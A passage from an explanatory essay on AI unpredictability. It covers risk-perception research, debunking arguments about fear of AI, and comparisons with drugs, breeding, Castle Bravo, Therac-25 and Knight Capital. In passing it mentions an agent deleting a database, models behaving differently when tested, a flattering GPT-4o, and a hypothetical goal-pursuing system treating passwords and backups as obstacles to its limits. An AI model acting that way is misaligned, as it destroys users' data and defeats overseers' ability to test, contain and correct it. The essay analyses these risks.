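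There is some evidence for this kind of caution. Nine years before the column appeared, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and hired 55% more radiologists. Amodei also notes that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they can't set firm limits on its errors. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out systems that nobody can explain.

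Zuckerman sympathises with the paper but objects to the word "normal", because it suggests that AI fails in familiar ways. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The likely cause was a faulty standing instruction from its developer, xAI. People used to ordinary software would not expect a question about the weather to produce a political tirade. Still, the episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, since the failure was obvious and brief.

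Their reply is weaker where nobody imposes the limits. Hospitals have regulators and long habits of caution, but Crane needed no one's permission to use an AI tool where it could reach his customers' records. Some fields are also changing much faster than the paper's timescale of decades. Amodei writes in his later essay that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their programming to AI.

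Resilience also depends on failures not happening all at once. Crane's customers could wait three days because the rest of the economy was working normally. If the same flaw had struck thousands of companies on one afternoon, the people who repair databases would have had thousands to fix at the same time. Some harms cannot be undone. Amodei considers biology the most frightening area of misuse, because a model that guided an ordinary person through making a biological weapon could contribute to millions of deaths.

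How well containment works depends most of all on whether failures are erratic or steady. An erratic agent may delete a database, but it has no tendency to seek out the backup too. If Hägele and colleagues are right about how future systems will fail, ordinary precautions should prevent or repair a large share of the damage. A capable system that steadily pursued a wrong goal would be harder to contain, because it might treat passwords and backups as obstacles. The people who set its limits would have to predict how it might get around them.

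## Fear of the unknown as an explanation of the concern

Some critics think people fear AI because it is new and nobody can see how it works. In their view, the argument that unpredictability makes AI dangerous comes after the fear and is not its cause.

### The critics' case

People often fear new and invisible hazards more than familiar ones with a much worse record. Many people who would refuse to live near a nuclear power station drive to work every day, although cars kill far more people. AI is very likely to provoke the same reaction because it appeared suddenly, it works out of sight, and its makers admit that they can't fully explain it. People would probably feel uneasy about AI even if it were harmless, so their unease is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

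Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI "terrifies us partly because it is new", and partly because it resembles us so closely that we project our own nightmares onto it. In *AI won't render us obsolete*, the columnist Manu Joseph blames the fear on influential people who pass on their own anxiety. He also distrusts any idea that spreads fast, because he thinks truth spreads slowly. That is a bad rule, since news of the first moon landing went round the world within hours.

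The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, grants that systems like ChatGPT might soon kill everybody, but calls the claim "vague and unfalsifiable". The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, challenges the authority of the people who make it. He argues that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them "less reliable commentators, not more". Neither Ball nor Reed Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, thinks AI is harmless. Both complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from more real problems, which for Albergotti include economic and social upheaval.

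### What makes a hazard frightening

Psychologists have measured this kind of fear since the 1970s. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises the early work. Researchers asked people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on scales such as how new the hazard is, how well scientists understand it, whether a person exposed to it has any control, and how likely it is to kill. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds groups of ratings that do this and replaces each group with a single number. Slovic found that two such numbers captured most of the pattern in the ratings of 81 hazards.

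He called the first "dread". It is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, such as nuclear weapons. The second, "unknown", is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood, such as genetic engineering at the time. Ordinary people's judgements of how risky something is, and of how strictly governments should regulate it, correlated much more strongly with dread than with the unknown.

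When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, American college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths.

Slovic didn't conclude from this that the public was being silly, though it seems to support the critics. He pointed out that an accident is also a signal of what may happen later. A train crash that kills many people changes little, because people already understand how trains crash. A small accident in a poorly understood system may be the first sign of much worse ones, so someone who reacts strongly to it may be reasoning well from little information.

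Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Slovic's scales to AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Hazard | Rated risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
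| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was easily the least known of the seven, but only browsing the internet seemed less risky. Workers who found AI more of an unknown did not rate it as riskier (the correlation was −0.05), but those who found it more dreadful did (0.47). Differences in dread were associated with about 22% of the variation in rated risk.

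If fear of the unknown were the main cause of worry about AI, the first correlation should have been clearly positive. But the study is small, and it defined generative AI as tools that produce text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. A worker could consider ChatGPT a minor hazard in the office and still fear what may come after it. The scales are also less dependable than they once seemed. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied nine of them to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against both, and they did not always group into dread and unknown.

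Clinical psychologists study fear of the unknown as a trait that varies between people. *Into the unknown* (Carleton, 2016), a review of earlier theories and findings, defines it as a person's tendency to feel fear because they perceive that information is missing. Some people find this feeling very hard to bear, which psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. Carleton gives the example of a skydiver, who may respond to the unknowns by packing a second parachute, looking up how often parachutes fail, or staying on the ground. A companion paper, *Fear of the unknown*, proposes that this may be the fundamental fear beneath all anxiety. According to *A preliminary comparison of fundamental fears related to anxiety*, Carleton's other two candidates are fear of death and fear of pain.

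Some evidence suggests that fear of AI depends on temperament. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study of Chinese and German participants in which fear of AI went with neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious and upset. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of a large American survey, starts from the observation that people who find one technology threatening tend to find others threatening too. The critics can fairly cite both findings. But Carleton also notes that an unknown can make people curious instead of afraid if they feel safe enough. Missing information frightens people only if they already suspect that what they don't know could be bad.

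### Two urns

Economists have a cleaner way to show that people dislike unknown odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The second also holds only red and black balls, but you aren't told how many of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Most people prefer the first urn when they bet on red, and they still prefer it when they bet on black. Let *r* be the share of red balls they suppose the second urn to contain. The first preference makes sense only if *r* is below ½. The second makes sense only if 1 − *r* is below ½, which means that *r* is above ½. No number is both, so people who have these preferences can't simply be estimating the odds and choosing the better bet. Economists call the preference ambiguity aversion. (Carleton uses "ambiguity" for something else, a picture or situation that people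 can read in more than one way.)

In this game the aversion is a mistake, at least if all you care about is the chance of winning. You can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn. Your chance of winning is then

½ · *r* + ½ · (1 − *r*) = ½

whatever the urn contains, which is exactly what the first urn offers. Someone who pays $5 for the right to use the first urn has wasted the money.

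Small changes to the game make it sensible to avoid the second urn. One is that a stranger who wants you to lose fills it after hearing your colour. Another is that you have to draw many times from the same urn and could survive a few losses but not fifty in a row, so a wrong colour would ruin you.

Being allowed to test before betting matters even more. Suppose the second urn is either all red or all black, and you may draw one ball before you bet. That ball reveals the colour of all the others, so you are certain to win. Testing the first urn never raises your chance above one half, as long as you put the ball back each time, so the unknown urn is now the better one.

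A company that has built a new model is in much the same position. Its ignorance is a good reason to test the model before release, but a weaker reason never to release it. The comparison fails where models behave differently in tests, since a trial draw doesn't change what is in the urn. It also leaves out the unknown odds of doing without AI. A society that rejects a risky technology may miss a cure for a disease and will never find out.

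### An argument about causes

The critics' case is what philosophers call a debunking argument. It explains why people hold a belief in a way that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true:

1. People tend to fear things that are new, invisible and hard to understand, whether or not those things are dangerous.
2. AI is new, invisible and hard to understand.
3. So people would be afraid of AI even if it were safe.
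4. A fear that people would have in either case is no evidence of danger.
5. So the widespread fear of AI is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The argument is sound if the third step is true. But it doesn't follow that the danger is imaginary, though people often want to add this. A child may be afraid of the cellar only because it is dark, but the stairs could still be rotten.

Suppose somebody who has looked at no other evidence gives AI a 10% chance of being very dangerous, and thinks that 80% of people would worry about a safe AI and 95% about a dangerous one. On learning that a randomly chosen person is worried, they should raise the 10% to

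(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

If the two percentages were equal, it would stay at 10%. A successful debunking removes fear as evidence but does not affect the other evidence. This includes the experiments in which training on insecure code produced broad malice, because the researchers counted answers, and the count did not depend on whether anyone was afraid.

The argument is stronger against estimates that rest on judgement alone. After Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Geoffrey Hinton then called that figure "not unreasonable" on television. Nobody can derive such a number from a record of past extinctions, so temperament could easily influence it. *Large language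 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that human experts do not converge on a figure, whereas AI models do, averaging 10.2%. The models' agreement is hardly independent evidence, since they learned from what people had written.

Psychological explanations can undermine confidence as easily as fear. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers to rate their risk from digital threats compared with people of the same age and expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). The average answer was −0.56 among workers outside information technology and −1.12 among those in it. Most people can't be that much safer than their peers, and the information technology workers were more optimistic. An AI engineer's confidence may also have causes unrelated to the evidence.

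The argument therefore depends entirely on the third step, whether people would be just as afraid of a safe AI. This matters because fear that doesn't change with evidence deserves less weight than fear that does. Nobody can test this directly, but if fear of the unknown is the main cause, concern should fall as people get used to AI, most experts should not share it, and people should worry less about harms they can foresee.

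### Whether concern falls with familiarity

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 American adults in February 2024 and about 1,700 a year later. Participants rated AI science and its scientists on 13 points, each from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better opinions. AI scored worst on unintended consequences, at 2.26 in the first year and 2.33 in the second, compared with 2.93 and 2.85 for science in general. Overall opinions of AI did not change significantly between the surveys, although more Americans had started using it. The team takes this as a sign that the distrust is more than a passing panic.

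A year is a short time to get used to AI, which kept changing in the meantime. Someone comfortable with a chatbot that answered questions in 2024 might reasonably feel uneasy about an agent that spends money in 2026. Still, the distrust has lasted. In a March 2026 poll by the research firm Verasight, 52% of Americans thought AI's harms outweigh its benefits.

Studies comparing people have found mixed results on whether familiarity with AI reduces concern. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which familiarity with AI was associated with more trust, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky AI seems, but notes that little research has examined how these perceptions form.

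Even a clear fall in concern would be hard to interpret, because people may worry less as they gain experience while the danger stays the same. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a study of reactions to AI-generated political content, suggests that inexperienced users may overestimate the threat, while experienced users may underestimate it through overconfidence.

### Whether experts share it

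Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic experts on AI. Each participant rated 15 scenarios of what AI might do in the next ten years, drawn at random from a set of 71. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall, the public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, and the experts gave risks about a third as much weight as benefits.

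This fits the critics' view, as it resembles what Slovic found for nuclear power. But the scenarios ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat, so an average over them does not measure what experts think about a catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about that directly in a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Most of those invited did not reply, and the survey is old by the standards of the field, but it does show that some AI researchers are worried too.

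People who study other dangers are also worried. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents were former officials and retired officers, few of whom have trained a model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

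Ball would answer that AI researchers have a distorted view of their own field. He may be right, though the distortion could go either way, since people join AI companies both because they expect great benefits and because they fear disaster. But critics who dismiss worried experts as unreliable can't also cite calm experts as evidence. Existing expert opinion is divided, so expertise in AI evidently does not remove the worry, as expertise in nuclear power mostly did.

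### Whether people fear foreseeable harms as much

People seem to fear AI's familiar risks more than its unfamiliar ones. According to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different accounts of AI's risks and then measured their concern. Participants worried more about job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity.

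The same experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. People remained very concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. In a University of Zurich release, Gilardi said that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" However, the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers, and politicians with limited time may behave differently.

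Campaigners have found much the same thing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. The team offers several reasons for this, including that people avoid thinking about their own death. Most of its members work for advocacy or campaign organisations, so they have a motive to find out what moves people.

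Older and better-understood hazards also worry people at least as much. In GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023), 64% of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change very serious, while 26% said the same of AI. Verasight found that 90% of Americans wanted at least some regulation of AI and 91% wanted it for pharmaceuticals, so the AI figure does not by itself suggest panic.

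In all these surveys, it is unclear exactly what people mean when they call something risky. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports on German research in which how likely people thought an AI scenario was had little or no connection with how risky they rated it. They may have been rating how bad the scenario would be if it happened. Surveys of this kind can show what people dislike, but not whether they overestimate its probability.

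Fear of the unknown therefore explains the public's concern rather poorly. Most of that concern is about harms that people can picture in detail, such as losing work or being treated unfairly. Fear of the unknown may still explain part of the fear of extinction, which is a smaller and less studied part of the concern. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, lists unpredictability among the sources of anxiety about AI. It also reports Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's view that such anxiety rests on confusion, because people picture machines acting by themselves and forget the humans who build and run them. That criticism is less fair now that companies give AI agents passwords and let them act with less human involvement.

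### Panics and late warnings

Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies the effects of technology on young people, opened a 2020 paper with a doctor's report from 1941. The doctor had studied several hundred American children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Orben describes a cycle that has repeated itself with radio, television, video games and social media:

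1. A new technology spreads, and people begin to worry about it.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, without using what researchers learned about the previous technology.
4. Before they have reached a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and everybody starts worrying about that.

She compared this to the labour of Sisyphus. Her complaint is mainly about wasted research, and it could be valid even if the worries are true.

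TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* gives a longer list of alarms. In the 1940s newspapers called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon take control. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-copying machines that would consume all life, and the term "grey goo" became so notorious that by 2004 he wished he had never used it. An English professor coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times* in 1992, and the name stuck to genetically modified crops for years. The column concludes that "the scarier the coinage, the less anyone checks the maths behind it". It also concedes that the loudest alarms about AI come from the people who build it, which is new.

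Other warnings turned out to be right. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the 1920s the American doctor Alice Hamilton warned against adding lead to petrol, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. Neither material frightened the public much, because the habit that makes people overestimate strange hazards also makes them overlook familiar ones. Asbestos was familiar and useful for protecting buildings from fire, and its harm took decades to appear.

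Neither list shows whether the warnings about AI are right, because both contain only cases that people remembered. Estimating the odds from history would require a record of all warnings about new technologies, including the forgotten ones, and the share that came true. Nobody has such a record, and it would be hard to decide what belongs in it, since AI resembles the radio in some ways and a dangerous chemical in others.

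Some alarms are also difficult to classify. Lemire brings up the Year 2000 bug. People feared that computers that stored only the last two digits of the year would fail when 1999 ended. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years correcting the dates, so the outcome is consistent with both a false alarm and a real problem that they fixed in time.

Unlike other warnings, past warnings of extinction can only have been false alarms, because nobody would be alive to list them if one had come true. A list of past warnings would therefore look the same whether the next one had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of coming true.

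Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the harm, as well as the odds that the alarm is right. Suppose that only one alarm in 20 is right, that acting on an alarm costs $1 and always prevents the harm, and that ignoring a true one costs $100. Acting on all 20 costs $20, and ignoring all 20 costs $100, so acting is the better choice, even though the person who acts will be wrong 19 times and look foolish. If the harm were only $10, acting on all 20 would cost twice as much as ignoring them. Precautions against AI range from keeping a backup to halting research, and their costs vary enormously, so the history of false alarms is a much stronger argument against the expensive ones.

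### Who benefits from the mystery

Other critics suspect that AI companies encourage the fear. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, the columnist George Pitcher (2026) writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill us all. He argues that investment depends on attention, so "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". Prospect similarly accuses Silicon Valley of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose technology ordinary people cannot understand, and adds that the companies now seem to believe it.

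The motive is plausible, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. But frightening statements also invite regulation and lawsuits, and neither article shows that they bring in more money than they cost. Some of the loudest warnings have come from people who quit their jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

People's motives for calling AI systems mysterious, like the causes of their fear, do not settle whether the claim is true. If the mystery were a trade secret or a sales pitch, it should disappear when outsiders can examine everything. Anyone can download Olmo 3's weights, training data and code, yet its behaviour is still hard to trace to particular weights. In 1950, before anyone had a commercial reason to make AI seem mysterious, Turing expected the teachers of learning machines to be largely ignorant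 of what went on inside them.

Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) mentions critics who regard "we don't know how it works" as a way for companies to avoid accountability. They have a point. Nobody can yet say how billions of weights combine to produce a particular sentence, but a company does know, or can find out, which rewards it used, what its testers reported and why it went ahead. OpenAI traced the goblins largely to a reward it had designed, and it released the flattering version of GPT-4o after expert testers had told it that something seemed slightly off. Understanding the network would have helped in both cases, but the company could answer for its own decisions without that understanding.

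Axios also quotes Narayanan, later a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology". In 2023 he wrote that "the blackboxness of neural networks is vastly exaggerated" and that researchers had fantastic tools for reverse-engineering them. He thought the obstacles were cultural and political, because engineers admire people who build things more than people who understand them, and companies get more funding than research on AI's effects on society.

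He was right that a determined effort could uncover a good deal, as later work on components linked to misbehaviour showed. But he was too optimistic about the tools. Anthropic had the money and the inclination to use them, and still could not explain most of what its models do.

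## Comparison with drugs, breeding, software and other technologies

Outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand their own creations. Amodei writes in his 2025 essay that they are right to be concerned, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A footnote in the essay lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail: economies, snowflakes, cellular automata such as Wolfram's (grids of cells that follow simple rules), human evolution and the development of the brain.

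Few of these are technologies, so the list does not contradict him. But he also compares training a model to growing a plant, and farmers grew plants for thousands of years without knowing how a seed turns into one. To test his claim, it helps to ask the same questions about each technology:

- Did people know how it worked when they started using it?
- What limited the things it could do?
- Could they find a fault and repair it?
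- Do all copies fail together?
- Does it pursue tasks of its own?
- Can its makers forecast what the next version will be like?

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew that it relieved pain and fever, but nobody knew how until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. In 1995 other scientists published the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables, with a piece of the drug attached to it. People used aspirin for 72 or 96 years without understanding how it worked, depending on how much detail counts as understanding.

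Around 1980, years after the 1971 explanation, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors and parents stopped giving aspirin to these children without knowing how it contributed to the illness, and reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987 onwards.

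General anaesthesia is a more extreme case. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and scientists still cannot fully explain how it makes people unconscious. They can nevertheless predict the dose. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found independently that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs:

dose × solubility in oil ≈ constant

For nitrous oxide (laughing gas), the pressure that keeps half of patients still during an incision is about 1.04 atmospheres and the solubility is 1.4, so the product is about 1.5. For halothane the figures are 0.0075 and 224, which give about 1.7. Halothane is nearly 140 times as strong, yet the two products are within about 15% of each other. Researchers long took this rule, that the product is roughly constant, as evidence that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most now think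 anaesthetics act mainly on proteins, but the rule remains useful.

A rare drug reaction can go unidentified for decades. In 1960 doctors in Melbourne treated a young man with a broken leg who feared the anaesthetic more than the operation, because ten of his relatives had died after having one. He nearly died too. He had malignant hyperthermia, an inherited condition in which some anaesthetics make the body overheat. Estimates of its frequency range from one in 10,000 anaesthetics to one in 250,000, and surgeons had been using anaesthetics for 114 years before anyone described it.

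These drugs show that an opaque technology can be useful and fairly safe, but also that opacity can hide a rare failure for a century. The harm stayed limited mostly because a drug can do only a narrow range of things. Aspirin acts only on the person who swallows it, and an anaesthetist can turn off the gas. Predicting how a new drug will turn out is much harder than managing an old one. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because they don't work well enough or turn out to be unsafe.

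### Breeding

Breeding resembles training more closely than drug discovery does. A breeder chooses a trait, breeds from the animals or plants that come closest to it, and repeats this without having to know what changes inside them. People did this for thousands of years before Gregor Mendel published the first laws of heredity in 1866.

Breeders can now forecast the average result of a round of selection. Let *S* be the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average, and let *h*² be the heritability, roughly the share of the differences between individuals that they pass on. The next generation should then improve by

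*R* = *h*²*S*

If a flock of chickens averages 2.0 kg, the chosen parents average 2.4 kg and the heritability is 0.4, their offspring should average about 2.16 kg. Like a scaling law for loss, this calculation predicts only the quantity being measured. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps. It also contained unusually high levels of the natural poisons found in potatoes. The breeders had not selected for these poisons, much as the reward for goblins was unintended. The potato was withdrawn from the market in 1970.

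Crops also show how a flaw shared by many copies can cause widespread damage. By 1970 about 85% of American maize carried the same inherited factor, which made the plants' pollen sterile and saved seed companies from having to remove the male flowers by hand. A new strain of fungus was especially destructive to plants with this factor, and the country lost about 15% of its maize crop. The companies still had seed without the factor, so they could replace the vulnerable plants within a few years.

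Unlike a potato or a drug, a bred animal has aims of its own. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil to breed a bee better suited to the tropics. The next year, 26 swarms escaped. Their descendants, which defend their nests far more fiercely than European bees do, reached Texas in 1990. Kerr knew that African bees were aggressive, but nobody could recall them after they escaped because they could find food, multiply and spread without help.

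### A bomb and an airliner

Engineers can also be badly wrong about a device whose principles they know. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll, and it released 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives it as 6, with an expected range of 4 to 8.

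The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the usual explanation is that the designers counted on lithium-6 and ignored the contribution of lithium-7. The Nuclear Weapon Archive repeats this account, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also blames a misjudgement of the lithium fuel. But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls the lithium-7 explanation false. Bates and Chadwick both work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb.

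They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the chance of one of its reactions at less than a sixth of Los Alamos's estimate for lithium-7 that July. However, when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to its size. Lawrence Livermore got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the true reason may never be fully understood. Experts had therefore accepted a wrong explanation for decades, although it fitted the known facts.

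The planners misjudged the fallout as well as the size of the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away, and Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, considers this disaster avoidable despite the uncertainty about the yield. A 1952 test on another coral reef had produced similar contamination, but the wind had carried it over open sea. The monitors were on islands, so many planners believed there had been very little fallout.

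Even with an error this large, nobody had to consider whether the bomb might do something other than explode. The uncertainty was about how powerful the explosion would be. Later bombs in the same series erred in both directions. One released 11 megatons against an original forecast of 4, and another released about 0.11 against a forecast of 1.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in January and April 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a third in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin split after 3,057 flights, 1,221 of them real and the rest simulated. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a part that could easily withstand any one of them.

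Engineers had studied fatigue since the nineteenth century, and the manufacturer, de Havilland, had carefully tested for it. A section of cabin had lasted about 18,000 cycles, while the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The test overstated the life of the aircraft by a factor of up to 20 because engineers had earlier used the same section to check the cabin's strength at up to twice the normal pressure. That had slightly stretched the metal around the windows and accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue.

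Every Comet of that design would eventually have failed in the same way, though at different times. After investigators found the cause, de Havilland strengthened the cabin and changed the windows, and a new version entered service in 1958. Other aircraft designers could also use the investigation's findings about metal fatigue.

### Why ordinary programs surprise people

Amodei contrasts AI with ordinary software, in which a video-game character says a line because somebody programmed it to. But large programs also do many things nobody intended.

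The computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the US government on a planned defence against nuclear missiles, because he believed nobody could write trustworthy software for it. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains why the methods that make other engineering reliable do not work for programs.

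Traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous quantities, where a small change in the cause produces a small change in the effect. If a bridge sags by 1 cm under 10 tonnes and 2 cm under 20, an engineer can be confident that it will sag by about 1.5 cm under 15. A program that handles inputs of 10 and 20 correctly may still crash on 15, because one line makes it run different code for that value.

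Engineers can deal with a device that jumps between states if it has few of them, by testing them all. A program that stores just ten ordinary whole numbers of 32 bits each has

2³²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁶

possible states. Computer chips have enormous numbers of states too, but they consist largely of many copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test separately. Software has little repetition of this kind.

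Parnas thought that dividing a program into small, well-separated parts helped, but that people would still fail to foresee how the parts interact. He also considered mathematical proof, but every program he had seen proved correct was well under 500 lines long. In 2009, however, an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. But a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong, as Parnas also pointed out.

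He wrote that programming is, in practice, a "trial and error craft". Companies release a program when testers are finding new errors at a rate low enough for managers to accept. Developers of language models work in much the same way, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied.

Parnas had an even lower opinion of the AI of his day, which followed rules of thumb collected from human experts. Programmers added a rule whenever they found a case that the old ones didn't cover, and the result was usually "poorly understood and hard to predict". AI could evidently be opaque even when people had written every rule, before anyone trained it on large amounts of data.

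The scores that a neural network calculates are usually continuous, as in traditional engineering, but this gives little of the protection that Parnas had in mind. In adversarial photographs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the scores. A language model's input is text, and nothing lies halfway between "delete the file" and "don't delete the file".

### Two software failures that people traced

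The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could deliver either X-rays or electrons. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The patient was due to receive 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said that it could not give an overdose. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same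 correction for another patient, who also received a fatal dose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will, which depended on how fast she typed. After an operator chose a type of beam, the program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for changes only early in that time. If the operator corrected the entry after the checking stopped but before the eight seconds were up, the screen showed the new choice while some settings still belonged to the old one. The manufacturer fixed this by moving one instruction, so that the program kept checking until all the magnets were set, and by adding a test of whether the operator had finished editing.

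An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During set-up, the program repeated a routine several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the program checked the position of a turntable that held equipment for the beam. But the counter could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

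Suppose a tester had put the turntable in the wrong position and pressed the button 100 times at random moments. The chance of seeing nothing wrong would have been

(255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 68%

A programmer who read the relevant lines could have found the fault without running the machine. The repair set the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

Some software faults cannot be traced. Leveson and Turner report that nobody can determine which errors caused the first three Therac-25 accidents. They also warn that removing individual errors does not make a machine safe. The older Therac-20 contained the same editing error, but there it only blew fuses, because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-25's designers left out such circuits and relied on the software. Three decades later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls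 even the hardware backups that still exist.

People may also trace a fault too late. In July 2012 the stockbroking firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight trading servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the new code reused a signal that had once switched the old function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

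On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received customers' orders with this signal and bought and sold without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. During the trading, staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this activated the old function on those servers as well. The firm's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

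### Accidents that nobody foresees

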